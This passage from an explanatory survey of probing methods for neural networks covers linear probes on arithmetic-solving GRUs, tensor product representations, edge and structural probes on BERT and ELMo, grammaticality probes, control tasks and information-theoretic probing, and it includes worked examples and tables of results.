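| + | 5 | − | 3 | 8, − |
| 2 | 3 | − | 5 | 8, − |
| ) | 3 | − | 3 | |
| ) | 3 | + | 3 | |

After the 3, the running total is 8 − 3 = 5, while the current partial result is 3, because the inner bracket contains only a 3 so far. After the 2, the running total is 3 and the partial result is 5. Both procedures end with the right answer, so we can't tell from the network's output which one it is following, but we might be able to tell from its hidden states.

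Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict the running total after every symbol, another to predict the partial result, and a third to predict the sign. Each probe used the same weights at every step. They chose linear probes because they wanted the probe to read a value, not compute it. If the hidden state retained all the symbols so far, a powerful enough probe could do the arithmetic itself and succeed on both series.

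On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the running-total probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true running totals, compared with 0.52 for the partial-result probe. The sign probe was 98% to 100% accurate on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% accurate on those with nine. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative procedure and is unlikely to keep a full stack of partial results.

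A correlation of 0.52 doesn't mean that the network half follows the recursive procedure. The two series have a lot in common, since they start and end with the same values. In the table their correlation is 0.51, so a network that tracked only the running total would still appear to track the partial result to some extent. (That this is so close to 0.52 is a coincidence.)

The comparison also controls for the capacity of the probes, which many probing experiments do not. Both probes take the same hidden states as input and have the same number of weights, so a general ability of linear probes to fit anything would have helped both. However, the two series may not be equally easy to predict, because the partial result drops to zero at every opening bracket and the running total never makes such jumps.

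### Where the running total fits badly

The probe for the running total did very well on left-branching expressions, such as ((8 − 3) + 2), and poorly on right-branching ones, such as (8 − (3 + 2)). But the two procedures predict exactly the same values on left-branching expressions, because all the opening brackets come at the start, when there is nothing to put on the stack but zeros. The probe therefore did best on expressions that can't distinguish between the hypotheses. The correlation of 0.95 comes from expressions with all kinds of bracketing, on which the procedures do differ, so the overall comparison still favours the running total, though less strongly than the two correlations suggest.

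Veldhoen and colleagues thought the misfit was to be expected, because right-branching expressions put more on the stack. In the later paper, Hupkes and colleagues called it inconsistent with the cumulative procedure, which never has to retrieve a sign from the stack before the last number of a right-branching expression.

The later paper is right about the procedure as written, but a network could use a shortcut on left-branching expressions. In these, every closing bracket restores a plus, so the sign of the next number depends only on the most recent operator. In a right-branching expression, the sign depends on whether the number of minuses so far is odd or even, so the network has to store the sign throughout the expression and flip it at each minus. This may be why the GRU's own answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions.

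The probes' outputs also changed slightly at every symbol, although the running total changes only when a number arrives. The network apparently integrates each number gradually, which neither hypothesis predicts. A third procedure might fit better than both, but researchers can only use probing to compare procedures they think of.

The experiment also doesn't show that the network uses the running total to produce its answer. Showing that requires an intervention, such as the one in *Under the Hood* (2018), where Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to correct a language model's hidden states. Researchers continued to derive series of values from hypotheses and look for them in hidden states after recurrent networks fell out of wide use. They later used this method to look for belief states, a network's estimates of the state of a process that it can't observe directly.

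### Hidden states as sums of items and positions

Hupkes and colleagues also trained networks that follow the recursive procedure by design, because the researchers supply the tree structure of each expression. These networks combine the vectors of the left part $x_1$, the operator $x_2$ and the right part $x_3$ into

$$p = \tanh(W_L x_1 + W_M x_2 + W_R x_3 + b).$$

The vectors had only two entries, so the computation could be plotted. The matrices $W_L$ and $W_R$ mapped the numbers onto two almost perpendicular lines, so the sum preserved which number was on the left and which was on the right.

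In the late 1980s, Paul Smolensky proposed a general scheme of this kind, the tensor product representation. It describes a structure as a set of "fillers", such as the items in a list, each assigned to a "role", such as its position. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) argues that the hidden states of both recurrent networks and transformers have this form, and that this form explains why linear probes work.

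Give each item a vector $f$ and each position a vector $r$. The product $f r^\top$ is a table of numbers in which every entry of $f$ is multiplied by every entry of $r$, and a sequence is the sum of these products:

$$E = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top.$$

To recover the item at position $j$, one needs a vector $u_j$ whose dot product is 1 with $r_j$ and 0 with every other position vector. Such vectors exist if the position vectors are linearly independent. Then

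$$E\,u_j = \sum_i f_i\,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j.$$

For a two-item example, let item A have the vector $(1,2)$ and item B the vector $(2,1)$, and let the position vectors be $r_1 = (1,0)$ and $r_2 = (1,1)$. The sequences AB and BA become

$$E_{AB} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad E_{BA} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

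The first column is $(3,3)$ in both cases because it is the sum of the two item vectors, which loses their order just as an average of word vectors does. Only the second column records the order. The vector $u_1 = (1,-1)$ picks out the first position, and $E_{AB}\,u_1 = (3-2,\ 3-1) = (1,2)$, which is A. The vector $u_2 = (0,1)$ picks out the second position, and $E_{AB}\,u_2 = (2,1)$, which is B.

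A network's hidden state won't literally be such a table, so Zhang and McCoy allow for a linear transformation. They stack the columns of $E$ into one long vector, $\mathrm{vec}(E)$, and write

$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}(E) + b.$$

If this is correct, a probe for position $j$ follows from the formula:

1. Undo the transformation by computing $W^+(h-b)$, where $W^+$ is an approximate inverse of $W$.
2. Apply $u_j$ to the result, which gives an estimate of the item's vector.
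3. Score each possible item by the dot product of its vector with this estimate.

Every step is linear, so together they amount to an ordinary linear probe with the weights and constants

$$W_{\text{probe}} = F\,(u_j^\top \otimes I)\,W^+, \qquad b_{\text{probe}} = -W_{\text{probe}}\,b,$$

where the rows of $F$ are the item vectors and $u_j^\top \otimes I$ applies $u_j$ to the stacked table.

### Built probes against trained probes

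Zhang and McCoy tested this on small recurrent networks that perfectly copy or reverse sequences of six items drawn from a vocabulary of 20. For each network, they trained an encoder to reproduce the hidden state, in the form above, from the items and their positions. They then built a probe for each position from the encoder's weights and compared it with a linear probe trained in the usual way. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the six positions, where guessing would score 5%.

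| Network and task | Trained probes | Built probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, copying | 99.9 | 97.1 |
| Simple recurrent network, reversing | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| GRU, copying | 98.1 | 96.0 |
| GRU, reversing | 89.1 | 86.0 |
| LSTM, copying | 92.8 | 90.1 |
| LSTM, reversing | 83.0 | 81.5 |

The built probes come within about three points of the trained ones on average, and they mostly do badly at the same positions. They need no training of their own, but they still depend on labels, because the encoder learned from the correct items and positions. The encoder is also much larger than the probes it replaces. For a hidden state of 256 entries, $W$ alone has more than a million weights, while a trained probe for one position has about 5,000.

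Zhang and McCoy found better evidence for the formula by giving the decoder the approximate state instead of the real one. The decoder still produced the right sequence in 99.97% of cases, averaged over the six networks. The approximation therefore contains what the decoder needs, which a probe's accuracy alone couldn't have shown.

The GRU that reverses sequences shows that a probe can miss information that is in the hidden state. The trained probe identified the first item of the sequence only 58.7% of the time and the built one 57.3%, but the network always reproduced this item correctly at the end of its output, so the hidden state must contain it. Zhang and McCoy conclude that GRUs and LSTMs store sequences in a way that linear probes can't fully recover. The same could be true of the arithmetic network, where a linear probe's poor fit to the partial results was the main evidence against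 the recursive procedure.

For transformers, Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The built probes identified the subject, verb and object from the sentence vectors of Google's EmbeddingGemma with at least 99.8% accuracy, about the same as the trained probes. They did worse on ModernBERT's sentence vectors, where the built probe identified the subject with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 99.3% for the trained one.

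The formula fits large language models less closely. In three such models, the encoder explained 64% to 74% of the variance in the hidden state at the full stop, compared with at least 90% for the models that produce sentence vectors. The encoder could still predict the effect of an intervention. The researchers had the models complete a passive version of the sentence with the name of its subject, and swapped in hidden states from a run with a different subject. When they instead applied a change calculated from the encoder's vectors for the two subjects, the effects on the output were almost identical.

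All these experiments used fixed-length sequences or sentences with a fixed structure, and the researchers specified the roles in advance. In ordinary text, someone would first have to work out what the roles are.

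## Since 2018: looking for grammar in the layers of pretrained transformers

Until 2018, a typical language system started from one fixed vector per word. That year saw the release of ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT, a transformer from Google, which compute a hidden state for each word that depends on the rest of the sentence. ELMo learned to predict words from the words before or after them, and BERT learned to fill in missing words. Researchers could reuse the same trained network for parsing, answering questions and many other tasks, often with better results than earlier systems.

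Neither network was taught grammar, but grammar would have helped both in training. Hewitt's essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". Although the sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", the chef is the one who has run out, and a network that connects "was" to "chef" can better predict what comes next. Researchers wanted to know what these networks had learned about language, and in which layers.

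### Edge probing

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) probed ELMo, BERT, OpenAI's GPT and an older translation encoder with a method they called edge probing. The probe receives the hidden states of one or two marked stretches of a sentence, called spans, and predicts a label for them. In "Mary pushed John", for example, the spans could be "pushed" and "Mary", and the label would mark Mary as the one who did the pushing. The probe receives nothing from outside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from the hidden states inside them.

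The probe condenses each span into one vector by taking a weighted average with learned weights. A small nonlinear network then assigns a probability to each possible label. As a baseline, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on the context-free word vectors that each network starts from.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds. BERT-large is the 24-layer version of BERT. Each gain is relative to the network's own word vectors.

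| What the probe predicts | BERT-large, word vectors only | BERT-large, all layers | Gain | Gain for ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Type of phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| Grammatical relation between a word and its parent | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| Type of a named thing, such as person or organization | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Role in an event, such as who did it | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
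| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 | 8.7 |
| The same for deliberately ambiguous pronouns | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 | −0.8 |
| Attributes of a participant, such as awareness | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Real-world relation, such as cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 | 22.1 |

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context adds more information about syntax than about meaning. ELMo's gains mostly fit this conclusion, with the big exception of real-world relations. However, a single word such as "caused" often reveals the relation, and giving the baseline probe the words in the sentence closed more than 70% of the gap. BERT-large's gains fit the conclusion less well, since they were as large for identifying whether two phrases refer to the same thing as for grammatical relations. Its gain on ambiguous pronouns is uncertain because that score has a margin of error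 of about 6 points.

Two more baselines show how much of ELMo's gain depends on distant words. A probe given the context-free vectors of one neighbouring word on each side closed 72% of the gap between the first baseline and ELMo, and a probe given two words on each side closed 79%. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require the whole sentence, but ELMo's hidden states do carry some long-range information. ELMo's F1 score for grammatical relations fell by only 7 points when eight words stood between a word and its parent, while the local probes' scores fell quickly with distance. A copy of ELMo with random weights also beat the context-free vectors, although the trained weights accounted for over 70% of the improvement.

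### A pipeline inside BERT

Older language software often tagged parts of speech first, then parsed the sentence, found names, assigned roles in events, and finally worked out which phrases referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used two measures based on edge probing to test whether BERT's layers handle these tasks in the same order.

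The first measure comes from a probe that can read all $L$ layers at once. Its input for word $i$ is the mixture

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad \sum_\ell s_\ell = 1,$$

where training sets the scale $\gamma$ and the weights $s_\ell$. The average layer, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell$, then indicates where the probe found the most useful information.

For the second measure, they trained a series of probes, giving each one access to one more layer than the last. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in score from adding layer $\ell$, the "expected layer" is

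$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}.$$

Suppose a probe scores 80 on the word vectors alone, and 88, 90, 90 and 92 as layers 1 to 4 are added one at a time. The improvements are 8, 2, 0 and 2, so the expected layer is $(8 + 4 + 0 + 8)/12 \approx 1.7$.

By both measures, part of speech came first, followed by phrase types, grammatical relations, roles in events, and finally phrases that refer to the same thing. The order was broadly the same in the 12-layer version of BERT.

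In 2022, Niu, Lu and Penn posed the claim as a question in the title of their paper *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* The original results also give reason to doubt it, because the two measures point to different layers. In BERT-large, scores improved most in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think the early improvements come from easy examples, which a probe can guess from shallow statistics.

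If so, the expected layer depends on how many easy examples a dataset contains. In the calculation above, halving the number of examples that layer 1 resolves would change the improvements to 4, 2, 0 and 2 and move the expected layer from 1.7 to 2.0, with no change to the network. The tasks' datasets differ in difficulty, so part of the order could come from the data. An average layer also means little for participants' attributes and real-world relations, because their mixing weights were close to uniform.

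Individual sentences don't always follow the order either. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT's early layers labelled Toronto as a place. Once the probes on later layers had identified Toronto as the one being beaten, the label changed to organization, meaning the sports team. The classical pipeline finds names before it assigns roles, so it can't use the roles to decide what a name refers to.

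The order also does not show whether BERT uses any of these properties. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the information about part of speech.

### The structural probe

An edge probe receives the right spans and only has to label the connection between them. Hewitt and Manning instead tested whether one could recover the whole dependency tree from the hidden states. The probe's only parameters are the entries of the matrix $B$, which should make squared distances match the number of steps $d_T(w_i, w_j)$ between words in the tree. They trained it on sentences with hand-made trees by minimizing

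$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j) - \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\,\Big|,$$

where $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. Dividing by $|s|^2$ stops long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating.

Take the sentence "dogs chase cats". The verb is the root, and both nouns are attached to it, so each noun is one step from the verb and two steps from the other noun. Suppose the hidden states are

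$$h_{\text{dogs}} = (1,0,3), \qquad h_{\text{chase}} = (0,0,0), \qquad h_{\text{cats}} = (0,1,3),$$

where the third entry is large for animals. Let $B$ keep the first two entries and drop the third:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Pair of words | Steps in the tree | Squared distance without $B$ | Squared distance with $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 10 | 1 |
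| dogs, cats | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without $B$, the two nouns are closest because both are animals. Applying $B$ makes the distances match the tree exactly, so the loss for this sentence falls from $2(9+9+0)/9 = 4$ to 0. The factor of 2 appears because the sum counts each pair in both orders.

To turn distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning computed the minimum spanning tree, the set of connections that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to connect the closest pair, then keep connecting the next closest pair that doesn't close a loop. With $B$, this correctly connects "dogs" to "chase" and "chase" to "cats", but it would start by connecting "dogs" to "cats" if $B$ weren't used.

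Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones, and geometry may explain why. In "she gave him books", three words are attached to "gave". Each is one step from "gave" and two steps from the other two. With ordinary distances, "gave" would have to lie halfway between every two of the three words, which is impossible. With squared distances, the three words can lie in perpendicular directions from "gave", so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between any two of them is $1 + 1 = 2$.

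The distances don't show which word of a connected pair is the parent, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared norm $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$ predicts how many steps word $i$ is from the root. In the example, the $B$ used for distances also happens to predict depth, since it gives the verb a norm of 0 and the nouns a norm of 1.

The table shows results on newspaper sentences. The second column gives the percentage of the tree's connections that the probe recovered, the third gives the correlation between predicted and true distances, and the last shows how often the depth probe found the root.

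| Source of the tree or the vectors | Connections recovered | Distance correlation | Root found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word connected to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors passed through an untrained LSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT, 12-layer version, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
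| BERT, 24-layer version, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

Connecting each word to its neighbours recovers almost half the tree, and all of it for "dogs chase cats". The probe did much worse than this on context-free word vectors, so it can't parse sentences by itself. The untrained LSTM is a stronger baseline. It beat the chain of neighbours by 10.9 points and ELMo beat the chain by 28.1, which leaves 17.2 points for what ELMo learned. The best scores came from the middle layers of BERT. Letting $B$ produce more than 64 or 128 numbers from BERT-large's 1,024 didn't improve the trees, so the probe needed only a small part of each hidden state.

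Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a more powerful probe would almost certainly recover better trees. They were testing the strict hypothesis that, after a single linear map, the squared distance between any two words' vectors equals the distance between those words in the tree. Later work suggests that this is only approximately true. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, trained a parser with the same number of parameters as the structural probe. The parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the connections in English, though the structural probe did better on distance correlation. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, improved on the linear version in all six languages they tested.

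The structural probe also ignores the type of each connection, so it can't distinguish the subject of "chase" from its object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simon and colleagues, 2024) extended the probe to also predict the type and direction of each connection.

### Trees for nonsense sentences

A probe could recover the tree of an ordinary sentence partly from the meanings of its words. If a sentence contains "bone" and "chew", the bone is probably what someone is chewing, wherever the two words appear. But linguists usually treat grammar as separate from meaning. Noam Chomsky's example is "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is absurd but grammatical.

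Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested probes on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". They replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English corpus with invented words that look English, keeping endings such as the plural "-s". The grammatical tree of each sentence stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on grammar should have done equally well on both versions.

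They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using hidden states from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). The share of connections that the parser-like probe recovered was on average 15.4 percentage points lower on the nonsense sentences. It still did better than the baselines, with a lead of 20.4 points for BERT.

The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared its distance correlation with that of a baseline that ignores the words and predicts a typical tree for the sentence's length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 reached by connecting each word to the next.

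These drops are good evidence that the probes relied partly on meaning, but weaker evidence that the networks' hidden states lack a purely grammatical signal, as Hall Maudslay and Cotterell stress. Even if that signal exists, training on ordinary sentences doesn't discourage a probe from also using helpful clues from meaning. Training probes on nonsense sentences would be a fairer test, but there weren't enough invented words for that. The networks had also never seen the invented words in training, so their hidden states may have been unusual in ways unrelated to grammar.

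Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also consider the prediction target too simple. Without directions or types, five words can form only 125 trees, and some of these are much more common than others. With both, they can form over a billion. And since most connections in a sentence are easy, a probe can score well on average while failing on the few hard ones. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) addresses this problem by scoring the structural probe separately on each of 42 grammatical relations.

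### Can a probe tell whether a sentence is grammatical?

Two studies from 2026 took up a simpler question, whether the hidden states of newer language models separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Researchers usually test whether a model distinguishes the two by using the probability it gives to a sentence, but that probability also depends on the sentence's length, words and plausibility. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common kind of mistake, but a model probably rates it as more likely than a correct sentence with a long and unusual message.

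In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They trained logistic regression probes to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies, using the hidden state at the last token. They then tested the probes on sentences from linguists' collections, which contain subtler errors, such as "The cats licked itself".

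The probes beat probability on all three English collections. On BLiMP, the largest, probability reached an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.62 across six models, and the probes reached 0.71 to 0.79. BLiMP's sentences come in pairs that differ only slightly, so another measure is how often the grammatical sentence in a pair gets the higher score. Probability does much better on this measure than on AUROC, at 75% to 80%, compared with 80% to 88% for the probes, because comparing two nearly identical sentences cancels out most of the effects of length and vocabulary.

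Some kinds of error were exceptions. In all six models, probability picked the right sentence more often than the probe did in pairs that test "itself" against "themselves", and in pairs that test ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words the reader can fill in. The probe was much better on pairs that test words like "ever", which usually need a negation or a question.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, got less favourable results with a mass-mean probe. This probe averages the hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, then subtracts the ungrammatical average from the grammatical one, $\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. After centring the hidden states, it classifies a sentence as grammatical if $\theta \cdot h > 0$. On BLiMP's pairs, the probe ranged from 13.4 percentage points worse than probability to 6.9 points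 better, depending on the model. Overall, they found that probability tended to detect errors more effectively.

The designs of the two studies can explain most of this difference.

| | Wang and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Logistic regression | Difference between two averages |
| Layer | The best one on held-out data, usually in the middle | The last |
| Training sentences | Up to 80,000 | 1,600 |
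| Source of ungrammatical sentences | Random damage to ordinary text | Examples from linguistics papers and a textbook |
| Models | 6, with 1 to 9 billion parameters | 25, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters |

Li and Kim attribute their lower accuracies to deliberately using a very simple probe and not looking for the best layer. Compared with probability, their probe did worst in the small models, which Wang and colleagues didn't test, and it did better than probability in some of the larger models. They also report how often the probe correctly classified single sentences. This is harder than choosing between two members of a pair, so a lower score doesn't show that the hidden states contain less information than the probabilities.

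Both studies found that the probes transfer to errors they weren't trained on. Wang and colleagues trained their probes only on crude damage. Li and Kim trained probes on one kind of error at a time and tested them on others. Accuracy averaged 6.6 points higher on the kind of error a probe had been trained on, but leaving out these cases barely changed how often the probes succeeded. As a control, they probed the word just before each error. The probes failed there, as they should, because neither sentence contains a mistake up to that point.

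Transfer to other languages varied more. Wang and colleagues' English probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B reached an AUROC of 0.83 on Swedish and 0.65 on Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for probability. But on pairs of Dutch sentences, probability did better in all four models they tested. In Meta's Llama models, Li and Kim's English-trained probes succeeded on other languages almost as often as probes trained on those languages, but in Qwen3-4B and one of the OLMo models they succeeded much less often.

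A grammaticality probe could still be detecting something else, such as how probable a sentence is. To test this, Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe that relied on probability would learn the wrong rule. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points. Wang and colleagues found that their probes were worse than sentence probability at distinguishing plausible sentences from implausible ones. Since both kinds of sentence were grammatical, this is some evidence that the probes detect grammaticality rather than probability.

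Li and Kim also ran a version of the nonsense-word test with real words. They trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on sentences whose verbs don't fit their subjects or objects, as in Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on average, much less than Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found. But the two results are hard to compare, because judging whether a sentence is grammatical is a different task from recovering its tree, and the network is familiar with real words but not invented ones. Li and Kim plan to test their probes on invented words next.

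## Since 2018: how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe

Probes can do almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* while comparing training tasks. They trained LSTMs to translate, predict the next word, reproduce their input or produce the neighbouring sentences, then probed them for grammar. As a baseline, they probed an untrained LSTM with random weights.

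Their probe had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted each word's part of speech and its supertag, one of 1,327 labels that describe in detail how a word combines with the words around it. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of always choosing a word's most common label, of the probe on the better layer of the untrained LSTM, and of the probe on the better layer of a language model trained in both directions on 63 million sentences.

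| Label | Share of the probe's training data | Word's most common label | Untrained LSTM | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the training data, the untrained network was only 3 points behind the language model on part of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. With 1% of the data, the untrained network did worse than choosing each word's most common label, while the language model's part-of-speech accuracy fell by only 2 points.

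Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that an untrained LSTM mixes the words around a position into its hidden state in a consistent way, so a probe with enough labelled examples can memorize the labels of particular word combinations. To test this, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word from the hidden state. Probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. The trained networks therefore kept less information about which words were nearby, yet probes on them did better on grammar, so that advantage can't come from memorizing word combinations.

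The amount of labelled data used to train the probe can change which network looks better. With all the labels, the untrained LSTM beat an auto-encoder trained on 63 million sentences by 2 points on part-of-speech prediction, but with 1% of the labels it trailed by 6 points.

### Control tasks

An untrained baseline shows how much a probe can do without the network's training. Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much a probe can memorize from the trained network's hidden states. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, drawn with the same frequencies as the real labels, and used it wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog" might always be an adverb and "the" always a verb.

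Hewitt and Liang made up these labels after the network was trained, so the network can't have learned them. A probe can predict them only by identifying each word from its hidden state and memorizing that word's label. Its best possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus any correct guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang call predicting these labels a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

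The table shows the results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, with weights of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 on the random one, so its extra capacity mostly helps it memorize rather than predict parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorizes a lot. The probes in the last two rows must compress the hidden state to 10 numbers before choosing among 45 labels, yet they lose almost no accuracy on the real task.

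Researchers at the time mostly restricted their probes with dropout, which randomly switches off entries during training. This didn't improve selectivity, which went from 4.5 to 4.1 for the probe with 1,000 hidden units. Smaller hidden layers, penalties on large weights and fewer training sentences could all raise selectivity, though only at well-chosen settings.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for finding each word's parent in the grammatical tree. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three parents: itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. The simplest probe scored 89.0% on real parents and 82.4% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. They still thought a nonlinear probe could be worth using here, because it was 3.3 points more accurate on real parents. Choosing between the probes therefore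 takes more than comparing selectivity. It also requires deciding how much memorizing capacity to accept for each point of accuracy.

The control task also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), and the second barely beats an untrained network that starts from the same word vectors (96.3%). On random labels, the probe scores 71.2% on the first layer, 65.2% on the second and 75.7% on the untrained network, so words are harder to identify from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer and the untrained network get some of their accuracy from knowing the word, and that the second layer may represent parts of speech at least as well. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the control task measures what a probe could memorize, not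 what it relied on when predicting real labels.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that this effort to restrain probes was a mistake. If probing is meant to measure how much information hidden states contain about a property, they said, the natural quantity to estimate is mutual information.

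Let $T$ be the label of a random word and $R$ its hidden state. The entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits it takes to communicate the label to someone who knows only how common each label is. The conditional entropy $H(T\mid R)$ is the average number of bits it takes if that person also has the hidden state and makes perfect use of it. The mutual information is the saving:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R).$$

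Nobody can compute $H(T\mid R)$ directly, because that would require the true probability of each label given each hidden state. A probe $q$ only approximates these probabilities. Its average loss in bits, $H_q(T\mid R)$, is too high by an amount called the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect probe and positive for any other:

$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T\mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q).$$

It follows that

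$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the best one. For English parts of speech, $H(T)$ is 3.61 bits, and the strongest probe that Pimentel and colleagues could train on a multilingual version of BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. The hidden states therefore contain at least 3.38 bits about the label, setting aside sampling error. If a simpler probe had a loss of 0.40 bits, it would give a lower bound of 3.21 bits, which would also be true, but there would be no reason to prefer it.

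On this view, a probe can do well on new examples only if the hidden states contain information about the labels, and it finds that information by learning the task. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the hidden states encode the labels or the probe has merely learned the task.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. They argue that memorizing is part of knowing a language, since people have to learn words one by one, yet probes get higher selectivity scores if they memorize poorly. Labels in a control task also don't depend on context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it has the same label everywhere in the control task, so the ideal solution is a lookup table.

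The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their nonlinear probe often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe did so less often. They suspected that the nonlinear probe was itself combining signs of "plural" and "proper noun", which would misrepresent what ELMo encodes. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so it is less likely to mislead.

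### Why a hidden state can't add information

The argument has a second part, which threatens probing altogether. A network computes its hidden states from the sentence $S$ and nothing else. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, a computation can lose information about the label but can't add any:

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)).$$

Now suppose that BERT never gives two different sentences the same hidden states. This is very likely, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. Then one could in principle work out the sentence from the hidden states. Call this inverse computation $\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}$. It can't add information either, so

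$$I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S).$$

Both inequalities can hold only if the two sides are equal, so BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

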